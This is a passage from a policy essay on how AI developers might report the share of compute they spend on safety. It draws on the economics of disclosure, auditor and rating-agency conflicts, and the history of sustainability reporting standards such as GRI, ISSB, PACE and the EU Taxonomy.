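Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give easily measured tasks and tasks that are hard to measure to different people, and to offer strong incentives only for the easily measured ones. A developer could apply this by judging its threat analysts on something other than compute. These distortions arise only if somebody acts on the figure, so a safety share that investors, recruits and regulators ignore would have little effect, good or bad.

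### Auditors who depend on their clients

Unravelling requires verification, which an outside check could supply. However, the company usually chooses and pays the checker, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how audit offices treat their large clients, traces this argument to DeAngelo's 1981 work. An auditor that bid below cost to win a client has even more to lose, because it needs the fees from later years to make up the difference.

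*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the conflict of interest at credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will default. The borrower sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. The agency therefore weighs the fee for a flattering rating against the damage to its reputation if the borrower later defaults. Inflated ratings become more likely when more investors take ratings at face value, when the agency is less likely to be caught, or when the client brings more business.

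More competition can make matters worse, because the borrower can shop around. Suppose each agency is honest but wrongly rates a bad investment as good 20% of the time. With one agency, the borrower has a 20% chance of a good rating. With two agencies that make independent errors, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and the borrower publishes only a good one. Bolton and colleagues recommend that the borrower pay before seeing the result, that agencies disclose every rating they produce, and that a regulator oversee their methods. Oversight is needed because an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work carefully.

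All three measures would suit checks on safety shares, because the main clients would be a handful of frontier developers and an assurance firm would depend heavily on each one. An unpaid evaluator such as METR has no fee to lose, but it still depends on the developer for access and may want to be invited back.

Auditors sometimes resist the pressure to please clients. *Does Size Matter?* found that among potentially distressed companies, an audit office's larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that give managers room to adjust profits. One plausible explanation is that a failed audit of a large client exposes the auditor to larger lawsuits and more damage to its reputation. An assurance firm that faced no such lawsuits over a safety share would have less reason for caution. In the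 Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for auditors' conflict of interest, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

### The deterrence condition

Lyon and Maxwell's company can hide the truth but cannot lie. A developer whose figures nobody verifies can do both. An outright lie pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from overstating the figure, p is the probability of detection and punishment, and F is the penalty. Suppose that an inflated safety share brings a developer $5 million, perhaps through cheaper finance, and that the penalty is $20 million. If p is 0.1, the expected penalty is $2 million and the lie pays. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is $6 million and it does not. The break-even probability is 0.25, or 0.2 if the developer must also give back the gain when caught.

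A developer is penalized only if somebody checks the figure, finds the error and proves it well enough to impose the penalty. If these steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, the probability of a penalty, p, is 10%. Checking every developer instead of half of them would raise p only to 20%, which is still too low to deter a developer that keeps its gain.

Larger penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.01, the penalty for a lie that gains a company $5 million would have to exceed $500 million. A company selling shares to the public could gain far more. If it gained $500 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.7 billion even with p at 0.3.

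The condition also assumes that the person who decides to lie bears the penalty. A manager whose bonus depends on the safety share may collect the bonus years before the company pays a fine. Raising p or F also would not deter a developer that relies on a generous definition instead of lying.

### The size of each effect

These models predict the direction of each pressure's effect, but seldom its size. Before Lyon and Maxwell's paper, some studies had found that dirtier companies disclosed more about the environment, and others that cleaner companies did. Their model can produce either pattern, depending on how much scrutiny companies face and how well they know their own results. It therefore can't predict whether new penalties for safety-washing would increase or reduce disclosure by AI developers. The effect depends on how many developers resemble the company in the middle column of the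 table.

The displacement rate s is just as uncertain. Estimating it would require tracking how a developer's safety staff spend their time before and after outsiders start rewarding the developer's compute share. Theory also cannot predict whether an auditor's fear for its reputation will outweigh its wish to keep a client.

The probability of detection is especially hard to estimate from enforcement records because they include only the companies that were caught. A regulator that has punished ten developers for overstating their figures may have missed one other or ninety others. It could estimate how many it missed by rechecking a random sample of the figures that nobody had questioned.

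## How common reporting standards developed, from GRI to ISSB

In the 1980s, each company chose the topics, years and measures in its environmental reports, so readers had no common unit like the apple in Grossman's example. Since then, campaigners, accountants and governments have been writing common rules, which differ most over whose interests determine what a company must report.

### From the Ceres Principles to GRI's letter grades

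In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. That September Ceres, a new coalition of investors and environmental groups, published ten principles for companies to sign. Most covered conduct, such as cutting waste and saving energy, but the last committed each signatory to evaluate itself every year and publish the results on a standard form. Signing was voluntary, and no Fortune 500 company signed until the oil refiner Sun Company did in 1993.

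The form had more influence than the pledge. In 1997 Ceres and the Tellus Institute, a research group in Boston, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) to develop a form that any company in the world could use. GRI's first guidelines, published in 2000, covered economic and social matters as well as the environment.

GRI's third version, G3, came out in 2006 and introduced "application levels", which showed how much of the guidelines a company had followed.

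| Level | Performance indicators the company had to report |
|---|---|
| C | At least 10, including one economic, one environmental and one social |
| B | At least 20, spread over six categories, with an account of how management handles each category |
| A | Every core indicator, or an explanation for each one left out |

A plus sign after the letter meant the company had obtained outside assurance. Companies declared their own level, though they could ask GRI or someone else to check it.

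GRI insisted that the letters were not marks for quality. Reuters Events, a business news service, quoted GRI's board chairman, Mark Moody-Stuart, as saying, "We do not say for any indicator: 'You fail'". The same article criticised the low entry standard, which did not require some reporting organisations to follow GRI's principle of accuracy or commit to a balanced report.

Readers could still easily mistake the letters for grades. ITC, India's largest cigarette maker, declared its level as A+ in its *Sustainability Report 2010* (2010). The A meant that ITC had either reported each core indicator or explained why it had not, and the plus meant that someone outside the company had provided assurance, so the A+ did not measure the harm from smoking.

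The levels also changed what companies reported. According to BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability, most reporting companies thought the levels had turned reporting into box-ticking, and some published indicators that were immaterial to their business just to reach a higher level. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this behaviour when outsiders reward the part of a job they can count. A later Reuters Events article argued that if a measure looks like a quality mark and people use it as one, it becomes one, whatever its makers intended.

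GRI dropped its A, B and C application levels in the fourth version of its guidelines, G4, which IAS Plus' *GRI updates sustainability reporting guidance* (2013) dates to May 2013. Companies could now report "in accordance" with the guidelines at a core or a comprehensive level, and the comprehensive level required more disclosure on strategy, governance and ethics. At both levels, companies first assessed which topics were material. G4 also removed the plus sign that had marked assured reports, as Cohen notes in a guide to G4.

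In GRI's *Public comments to revisions on the reporting model in the universal standards*, one commenter complained that the two reporting levels, core and comprehensive, had split companies into "Class A" and "Class B". A German consultancy wanted GRI to bring back the levels A, B and C because the letters gave companies a path to follow. The 2021 standards have no such levels for companies reporting in accordance with GRI.

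The German consultancy had a point, since a company starting from nothing can reach level C in its first year and aim for B, whereas an all-or-nothing standard may deter it from reporting at all. But GRI's experience is directly relevant to safety shares, because percentages are even easier to rank than letters. If one developer publishes 6% and another 26%, a note explaining that the figures aren't grades will probably have as little effect as GRI's denials did.

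### SASB, TCFD and the investor standards

While GRI wrote for everyone with an interest in a company, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in the United States in 2011, wrote only for investors. It reasoned that investors need different facts about a bank than about a coal mine. Its 2018 standards cover 77 industries, with an average of about 13 metrics each. The metrics for software companies include energy use, the number of data breaches and users affected, losses from privacy lawsuits, and service interruptions. Two software companies that report these metrics are much easier to compare than two that chose different topics for their GRI reports. But a fixed list goes out of date, and SASB's list for software has no metric for the dangers of a highly capable AI model.

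The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) covered only climate, but for every industry. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set it up in 2015 out of concern that investors were misjudging climate risk. In 2017 the task force recommended eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. For the most unusual of these, companies would describe how their strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. A coal company, for example, would explain how its business would change if governments kept their climate commitments.

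By then companies were complaining of an "alphabet soup" of overlapping standards. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules used in most of the world outside the United States, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to combine the standards written for investors. The foundation absorbed SASB's standards in 2022 and took over the TCFD's monitoring work after the task force disbanded in 2023.

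The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1, the general standard, requires a company to disclose every sustainability-related risk and opportunity that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The company must publish these disclosures with its financial statements, for the same period and group of companies, which settles much of the reporting boundary. Where no ISSB standard covers a topic, the company must consider SASB's metrics for its industry. IFRS S2 covers climate and keeps the TCFD's four headings. It requires figures for direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2) and emissions in the rest of the value chain, from suppliers to customers (Scope 3). It also requires scenario analysis and, in a few places, amounts of money.

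IFRS S1 also has a rule on commercially sensitive information that would suit AI developers. A company may omit such information about an opportunity, but not about a risk. It must disclose that it has omitted something and reconsider the omission at each reporting date. Anthropic's agreement with METR was weaker because, although it let METR disclose that redactions existed, it also let Anthropic redact evidence about risk.

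### Two kinds of materiality

The ISSB and GRI both tell companies to report what is material, but they define it differently. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, distinguishes financial materiality from impact materiality by audience. Financial materiality covers information that matters to investors, lenders and other creditors. Impact materiality covers effects on people and the environment, and its main readers are campaign groups, governments and academics. The ISSB uses financial materiality, while GRI's 2021 standards use impact materiality. AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association, quotes GRI's definition of material topics as an organisation's "most significant impacts on the economy, environment, and people".

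For example, if a factory poisons a river, the pollution meets both tests if the law makes the factory pay for the clean-up, but only the impact test if the law doesn't and the factory's customers don't care.

GRI had also widened the range of impacts it told companies to consider. Sustainable Brands' *G4 Revamps Materiality While Staying True to Its Roots* reports that G4 covered the impacts of all a company's activities, products and relationships, inside or outside the organisation. For an AI developer, this would include what customers and criminals do with its models, as well as what happens in its own offices and data centres.

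Suppose a developer worth $300 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping somebody do $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm to outsiders is $2 billion a year. The developer's shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $300 million a year, or 15% of the harm. IFRS S1 allows for unlikely events with very large effects, and most investors would want to know about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything. A report that follows the investor test would therefore probably include the risk, but it would understate its size, and by more for larger catastrophes.

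A test of materiality to investors can miss smaller harms completely. If fraudsters use a developer's AI model to take $50 million a year from strangers, and no court holds the developer responsible, a developer with billions in revenue could reasonably judge the matter immaterial to its investors. Under GRI's test, it would have to weigh how serious the fraud was and how many people it hurt.

Defenders of the investor test argue that harm to outsiders tends to come back to the company as lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Allison-Hope and colleagues make a related point, writing that the two kinds of materiality are connected and that their relative weight changes over time. Tobacco and asbestos companies did eventually pay for harm they had once treated as somebody else's problem. But this took decades, and it happened because survivors were there to sue and the companies still existed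 to pay them.

GRI's impact test is therefore better for harm to outsiders, but the company decides which of its impacts are most significant. A developer that sincerely believed its models could not help build a weapon would leave the subject out, and its report would still follow the standard. The test also doesn't necessarily lead to a spending figure, because a company reporting under GRI can describe the actions it takes on each material topic without giving their cost.

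The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 (CSRD) requires companies to apply both tests and report any topic that passes either one, an approach called "double materiality". The detailed rules, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), followed in 2023. They contain more than a thousand possible data points, including the money allocated to major action plans. The Commission expected about 50,000 companies to report, more than four times as many as under the previous law. The first of them published their reports in 2025, as the EU was starting to scale back the requirements.

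### The retreat from mandatory reporting

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed an "Omnibus" package of cuts. A first law, passed within two months, delayed the directive by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. A second, adopted in February 2026, requires reporting only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The Commission's original proposal, with a lower turnover threshold, would already have exempted about 80% of the companies covered. The EU also dropped its plan for industry-specific standards. Its technical adviser, EFRAG, drafted simpler rules with about 61% fewer compulsory data points.

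The directive still requires double materiality. From the 2028 financial year, it will also apply to groups based outside the EU that have more than €450 million in EU turnover and a large enough subsidiary or branch there. This could include the largest American AI developers, which would then have to consider their effects on outsiders in a legally required report.

Climate reporting has never become compulsory at the federal level in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule in March 2024 but suspended it a month later, after states and business groups sued. The rule covered only matters material to investors and left out Scope 3 emissions. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That September, the appeals court put the case on hold until the agency either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

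California passed two disclosure laws of its own in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions, starting with Scopes 1 and 2 in 2026 and adding Scope 3 in 2027. The state regulator set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first Scope 1 and 2 reports. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years, under the TCFD's recommendations or the ISSB's standard. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 while it considered a free-speech challenge led by the US Chamber of Commerce, but it let SB 253 proceed.

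SB 253 applies to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and now have annual revenue far above $1 billion, so the law should cover them. Both would then be legally required to count the carbon dioxide from their electricity, but not the computing power they use for safety research.

Elsewhere the ISSB's standards have continued to spread. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted them, used them in some other way or were completing the steps to do so. Their commitments vary widely. Japan is phasing the standards in, starting with its most valuable listed companies for the year ending March 2027. Canada's securities regulators paused work on a compulsory climate rule in April 2025. Australia has required climate reports from its largest companies since January 2025 but made the general standard, S1, voluntary.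 Risks from AI models could enter an ISSB report only through S1, so a climate-only rule does not require companies to report them.

Supporters of the cuts mainly argue that reporting costs too much. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, written at the Commission's request, Mario Draghi called sustainability reporting a major regulatory burden. The Commission estimated that its first simplification packages, which included the reporting cuts, would save about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. Much of the cost of reporting is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. The SEC estimated that its own rule would cost a company between roughly $200,000 and $740,000 a year. The lower figure is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 million in annual revenue, while the higher one is under 0.1% for a company with $1 billion.

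Investor groups and the European Central Bank objected to the cuts. A bank that lends to an exempt company still has to judge the company's climate risk, so it sends its own questionnaire, and the company may have to fill in several different forms instead of one. The central bank suggested a simpler standard for companies with 500 to 1,000 employees instead of a complete exemption. Many companies had also already spent money they can't recover on data systems for their first report.

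The €6.3 billion leaves out what readers lose. Nobody has an equally firm figure for that loss, which helps explain why the cost argument won, though the loss may not be small. The argument would be much weaker against a reporting duty for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and they are very large. METR also needed fewer than three full-time staff to study Anthropic's research speed, which is a harder question than how a company divides its compute.

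### The Hiroshima reporting framework

AI's closest equivalent to GRI is a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 and agreed the code later that year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, then wrote the questionnaire. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round, which opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections.

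Companies treated the form very differently. Bogen and colleagues report that Anthropic's submission ran to 10 pages, Google's to 28, OpenAI's to 30 and Microsoft's to 60. Of the 24 reports in the study, 13 described the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Many did not distinguish current practices from plans. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the answers were high-level and hard to verify. They partly blame the wording of the questions, many of which companies could answer by confirming that a practice existed.

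The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2025) has a section on "research and investment to advance AI safety". Its first question is how an organisation advances research and investment in security, safety, fairness and several other fields. The section has no question about how much the organisation invests. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to five sections of the company's Transparency Hub and gives no figure. Bogen and colleagues found such links common among larger companies and warned that they make changes over time hard to follow, because a company can edit the linked page after filing the report.

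The OECD launched version 2.0 of its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework* on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler structure, meant to attract smaller companies, and more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. Tick-boxes replaced many of the open questions, which should make answers easier to compare but makes them less informative about safety resources. Question 28 lists research and investment areas, including "Safety", followed by a space to describe the main initiatives. A developer with two safety researchers would tick the same box as one with five hundred.

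A company may volunteer a figure in that space, but nothing in the instructions prompts it to. The only cost estimate on the form is an optional one for the staff time and annual expense of compliance activities. A developer could therefore answer every question without disclosing what it spends on safety research.

Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation itself attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove a participant that knowingly gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would first have to discover the problem. For the deterrence condition, this means that the probability of detection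 is low and the penalty is removal from a web page.

That page had 35 reports for 2026 by 19 November. The OECD lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the participants, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had pledged to use the new version, but neither had a 2026 report on the list. Meta and xAI do not appear on the list for either year.

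Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and making clear which parts of a report an outsider has audited. Companies may resist anything that looks like a score. In an earlier University of Tokyo study, which Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviews with 11 participating organisations drew objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. GRI's history gives these objections some support, but the OECD could ask companies for the amounts of their safety compute and total R&D compute, and the definitions behind both, without scoring the companies.

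### The Partnership on AI's review of 50 companies

The other approach is to cover AI in the financial and sustainability reports that companies already publish. In November 2025 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published the review by Allison-Hope and colleagues of how much companies were doing this. They read more than 200 reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, using a list of topics structured like the ISSB, GRI and EU standards. A company got credit for any mention of a topic, and borderline cases counted, so the results are generous to the companies.

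The companies wrote most about dangers to themselves, as expected under the investor test, though many financial reports also discussed harm to the public. Of the 50 companies, 42 mentioned the risk of breaking laws on technology, nearly always in a financial report, and 34 mentioned effects on privacy. Only five described concerns that outsiders had raised with them. Three, all technology companies, mentioned effects on national or global security, the category closest to the catastrophes that much safety research is meant to prevent.

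The companies published few numbers about AI's effects on people. Almost everything they disclosed on the subject was principles, policies and descriptions of programmes. Some mentioned their model cards, the technical documents that developers publish with a new model, but did not include the cards' findings in their formal reports.

The review looked for evidence that a company gives responsible AI "appropriate resources (people, budget, time)". At most half of the companies provided any, and fewer than a quarter did so in a report for investors. The review checked only whether such evidence appeared, regardless of the amount of resources, so a sentence about a dedicated team could be enough. "Responsible AI" is also much broader than safety research, since it includes privacy and fairness.

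Fourteen companies, twelve of them in technology, warned investors in their financial reports that deploying AI responsibly would increase their costs. None said so in a sustainability or AI report. The companies don't disclose the amount to investors, who read about safety as an expense that might grow, or to the public, who read about it as a commitment.

Neither the Hiroshima form nor the Partnership on AI's review calls for disclosure of safety spending, and the established standards don't fill the gap. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), the short version of the review, notes that GRI, the ISSB and the EU rules concentrate on older subjects such as climate change and labour conditions in supply chains. It proposes first developing a common method for companies to identify their AI-related impacts and risks, then recommending what to disclose. It does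 not specify which numbers those recommendations should include.

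## Records of environmental spending and the rules for counting it

Since the 1970s, governments and standard-setters have asked companies what they spend on the environment. Spending with more than one purpose has been the hardest to count. A factory that replaces an old furnace with a cleaner one may also save fuel, much as a developer that trains a model to follow instructions also gets a product that sells better. Two rules for counting such costs recur. Under the incremental-cost rule, a company counts only the extra amount it spent because of the environmental aim. Under the main-purpose rule, it counts a project's whole cost if the main purpose is environmental, and none of it otherwise.

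### The US abatement survey

The US Census Bureau launched the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey in 1973. Every year until 1994, except 1987, the Bureau asked a sample of factories, typically about 20,000, what they had spent on equipment and running costs to control pollution. It then stopped for lack of money, according to *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2007). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for two final rounds, covering 1999 and 2005.

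The law required factories to answer the PACE survey and the Bureau to keep each factory's answers confidential and use them only for statistics, so no company could use its own figure to impress customers. PACE therefore shows how hard environmental spending is to count even without greenwashing.

*PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004) separates pollution treatment from pollution prevention. Treatment deals with pollution that a factory has already produced, usually with add-on equipment such as a filter on a chimney. It is fairly easy to count because the filter has its own invoice and no other use. Prevention changes the process so that less pollution arises, and it is often inseparable from a larger project with commercial aims. To count it, someone at the factory has to estimate a baseline, meaning what the company would have spent if nobody had cared about pollution.

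The results can be odd. American power companies, for example, cut their sulphur emissions in the 1990s partly by switching to low-sulphur coal, and shipments of the main low-sulphur type rose by 67% between 1990 and 2000. This coal was cheaper than the coal it replaced, so a power company that switched may have had no incremental fuel cost to report, while a competitor that installed a scrubber to clean its exhaust gas could report millions of dollars.

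Spending on AI safety divides in the same way. A misuse filter resembles the scrubber, since the developer adds it to a finished model and can log the compute it uses. A training method that makes a model both less likely to deceive its users and better at its tasks resembles the redesigned process. Ross and colleagues note that abatement investment per dollar of value added had been falling while regulation generally became stricter, and suggest that companies were finding it harder to label investments as abatement. A developer that moved from adding filters to building safety into ordinary training could likewise report less safety spending, even if its models became safer.

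PACE also left out research and development, because companies usually pay for it at headquarters and the Bureau surveyed individual plants. That omission was tolerable in a survey of pollution controls, but an AI survey that left out research and development would miss most of what people mean by safety spending.

### Blank answers and broken series

Between 1988 and 1992, 57.2% of the data fields in the PACE records were blank. The Bureau counted blanks as zeros in its national totals, although some factories had presumably spent money without recording it. Among factories that reported investment in abatement equipment, 6% gave a figure larger than their total investment, though some of these discrepancies may come from errors in the separate survey that supplied the totals.

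The 1999 survey did more damage to the spending record. The EPA had changed the form substantially, for example by adding boxes for "information not available" and by no longer counting depreciation as an operating cost. Reported spending was about $15 billion, compared with an average of $27 billion a year from 1990 to 1994. Becker and Shadbegian, whose earlier study Ross and colleagues summarise, adjusted for the known differences and still found a 27% fall relative to value added. They thought the new form was the most likely cause. Anthropic could just as easily make its own figures hard to compare over time by changing how it classifies mixed-purpose work. If it published one period under both the old and new definitions, readers could see how much of any change came from the definition.

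Even complete survey answers may miss much of the cost. A scrubber, for instance, reduces the electricity a power station can sell. One study of steel mills found that each extra dollar of visible environmental cost came with $9 to $10 of extra total cost, and another put the productivity loss at $3.28 per dollar. But a study of oil refineries around Los Angeles found that abatement investment had made them more productive, in which case the survey would overstate the true cost. These results differ too much to provide a correction factor. For an AI developer, the equivalent hidden cost would be a delay such as OpenAI's two-week pause in training, which does not appear in any safety budget.

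The Bureau at first collected data on some outcomes as well as spending, including the weight of pollutants that factories removed. It dropped the outcome questions in 1986, which made it harder to tell what the money had achieved.

### How the 2005 form handled mixed projects

The White House budget office, which approves federal surveys, doubted that factories could give meaningful answers. It had allowed the 1999 survey for only one year. To win approval for another, the EPA tested a new form in two ways.

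The first was a pilot survey sent to 2,051 plants, mostly in heavily polluting industries. About 13% of the plants in the analysis reported no operating costs for pollution control, which Becker and Shadbegian found hard to believe. Some of the forms had gone to power companies' offices instead of their power stations, but the two also concluded that some respondents were untruthful. They then compared 444 plants' answers with those the same plants had given for 1994. Reported operating costs had fallen by about a fifth after inflation, with a steep drop in contract work, even though spending on wages and energy had risen. They suspected that vaguer instructions had led plants to leave out some costs, so the final version gained explicit lists of what to include and many worked examples.

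That version, in the Census Bureau's *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), applies both counting rules. Factories were to report only spending whose primary purpose was pollution abatement, and only the incremental part of it. They were to leave out investments that made commercial sense anyway and reduced pollution as a side benefit. But if a factory could specifically identify part of a project as abatement, it was to report that part.

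In one example, a factory spends $8 million on equipment for a dryer. A device that separates the dried material from the air accounts for $1.8 million, and the dryer would need it even without environmental law. The factory reports only the other $6.2 million, which buys a dust collector and a chimney stack to meet emissions standards. In another example, a factory switches from oil-based to water-based solvents for environmental reasons. Its labour costs rise from $100,000 to $125,000 and its materials costs from $10,000 to $15,000, so it reports the $30,000 increase. Both factories can calculate their environmental spending because they know what they would have spent otherwise, the first from the price of a separate machine and the second from the previous year's costs.

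The other test sent an engineer and an economist to tour each of 18 plants that had volunteered to fill in a draft of the form. Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian (2008), in *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey*, report that the visitors could make their own estimates for 74% of the reported costs. The plants reported about 97% of the capital spending that the visitors estimated but only 76% of the operating costs, mainly because two power companies had reported nothing for the electricity their pollution controls used. Without those two, the plants' reported operating costs were 34% higher than the visitors' estimates.

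The totals for equipment matched well, but those for running costs did not, which fits what the plants told the visitors. Companies often record a capital project's purpose in their accounts, but nobody meters the electricity used by the fan that blows dusty air through a filter. Some small factories counted all the electricity for their air-handling systems and others counted none. The sample was small, and because its members had volunteered, ordinary respondents may well have been less careful.

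Most plants understood both rules but didn't always know the facts they needed to apply them. One manufacturer, for example, had bought more accurate spray guns for its coatings. The guns saved material and cut emissions of harmful vapours, and the person filling in the form didn't know which benefit was the reason for buying them. Headquarters typically made investment decisions, so plant staff sometimes had to guess at the motive. A safety team asked to classify a training run that another team had approved could have the same problem.

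According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, manufacturers reported $5.9 billion of capital spending on pollution abatement for 2005. WaterWorld's *New report on pollution reduction costs of U.S. manufacturers* puts this at less than 5% of their new capital spending. The share was over 7% in the early 1990s, but the survey form changed twice between the two figures, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was real.

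### GRI's expenditure indicator

GRI asked whole companies for a similar total. Its 2006 guidelines included an indicator called EN30, which became G4-EN31 in the 2013 version. Wikirate's *Environmental Protection Expenditures (G4-EN31-a)*, a page on a site that collects company data, describes the indicator as "total environmental protection expenditures and investments by type". The types fell into two groups, one for waste disposal, emissions treatment and clean-up, and the other for prevention and environmental management.

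The second group included research and development, which PACE left out. GRI applied the incremental-cost rule to cleaner technology, telling companies to count only the extra cost beyond standard technology. GRI did not say how to identify the standard technology. Two companies that bought the same furnace could therefore report different sums if one compared it with the cheapest model on the market and the other with the model it was replacing.

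GRI said the indicator would let companies compare their environmental spending with their environmental results and see how efficiently they were using the money. That is a sensible use for a spending figure, but it also requires data on outcomes, and few companies had to publish even their spending. EN30 was an "additional" indicator in 2006, so a company could omit it without explanation and still declare level A.

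The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) dropped the indicator as a separate disclosure in its 2016 standards, and only optional parts of it remain. *GRI 306* (2016), the standard on effluents and waste, suggests that a company "can also disclose" what it spends on waste treatment and clean-up. GRI's reason for the change is less clear, but one plausible explanation is that the new standards divide the environment into topics such as energy, emissions and waste. G4 had listed total spending under the heading "Overall", which the 2016 standards do not have. A total for AI safety spending could disappear in the same way if a standard split AI safety into misuse, security and reliability and mentioned spending only as a suggestion under each.

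### The EU Taxonomy's capital-spending share

The EU Taxonomy is a legal list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable, with conditions for each. Since 2022, large companies have had to report how much of their business matches it. Capital expenditure, or CapEx, is the most relevant of their figures because it shows where a company is putting new money. The European Commission's *Content of KPIs to be disclosed by non-financial undertakings* defines it as a fraction:

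CapEx share = capital spending that meets the Taxonomy's conditions ÷ total capital spending

The denominator is the year's additions to the company's tangible and intangible assets, before depreciation. These additions already appear in the audited accounts, so a company has little room to choose a favorable total. No safety share has a denominator like this yet, because accounting rules don't define R&D compute.

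Spending normally counts toward the numerator only if it belongs to an activity that passes three tests. First, the activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or protecting water. Technical screening criteria define "substantially". For example, cars had to emit less than 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre until the end of 2025, and have had to emit none since. Second, the activity must do no significant harm to the other five objectives. A hydroelectric dam that emits almost no carbon dioxide still fails if it ruins the river for fish. Third, the company must meet minimum safeguards on matters such as human rights and labour. A company can also count spending under a published plan to bring an activity up to the criteria, normally within five years.

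Suppose a power company invests €200 million in a year, of which €120 million is for a wind farm that passes every test, €50 million is for a gas plant that fails, and €30 million is for offices and software. Its Taxonomy-aligned share of CapEx is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. The whole €120 million counts even if the company built the wind farm purely for profit. The Taxonomy classifies spending by what the company bought, regardless of motive or baseline, so it differs from both the main-purpose rule and the incremental-cost rule.

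This makes the figure much easier to check, because an engineer can measure grams of carbon dioxide but not intentions. It also makes the figure a poor measure of how much a company sacrifices, since a high share may mean only that the company is in the wind power business.

Companies first reported on these tests in 2023, for the 2022 financial year. The year before, they had reported only which of their activities were on the list. The European Commission has put the average share of capital investment that passes at about 20%, with much higher shares among utilities. The result depends heavily on industry, because a company whose main activity isn't on the list can score near zero however cleanly it operates. The Commission's *Amendments to Annexes I, II, III, IV, V, VII, IX and X* (2023) also requires a breakdown by environmental objective, so readers can at least see what the money was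 for.

Companies complained that the work was out of proportion to its value, and in July 2025 the European Commission adopted simpler rules. The *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) contains shorter reporting templates, and the same act loosens some of the no-significant-harm criteria, chiefly those on hazardous chemicals. The Commission estimated that non-financial companies would report 64% fewer data points. Under the amended law, a company may also skip the assessment for activities that together make up less than 10% of its turnover, and a parallel provision covers capital spending.

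An exemption of that size would seriously undermine the reporting of safety shares. Anthropic's safety work was about 6% of its R&D compute, so a developer with a similar share could skip assessing its entire safety effort as too small to matter.

Applying the Taxonomy's approach to AI would require a list of qualifying safety activities, each with a threshold. The list is feasible and could include testing for dangerous capabilities or research into a model's internal workings. Setting the thresholds is harder, because AI safety has no measure comparable to grams of CO2 per kilometre, and the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that some obvious candidates would mostly reward bigger models. The no-significant-harm test may transfer better. A safety project that also made models substantially more capable could fail it, so a developer would have to disclose which of its mixed-purpose projects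 did this. The test would still require a way to measure whether a capability gain was substantial.

### Capital deployment and the SEC's attribution test

The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) also requires a company to disclose how much capital it has "deployed towards climate-related risks and opportunities" through spending, lending or investing. The standard's list of defined terms doesn't include "deployed towards", so the company has to decide for itself whether a new furnace, for example, counts in full, in part or not at all.

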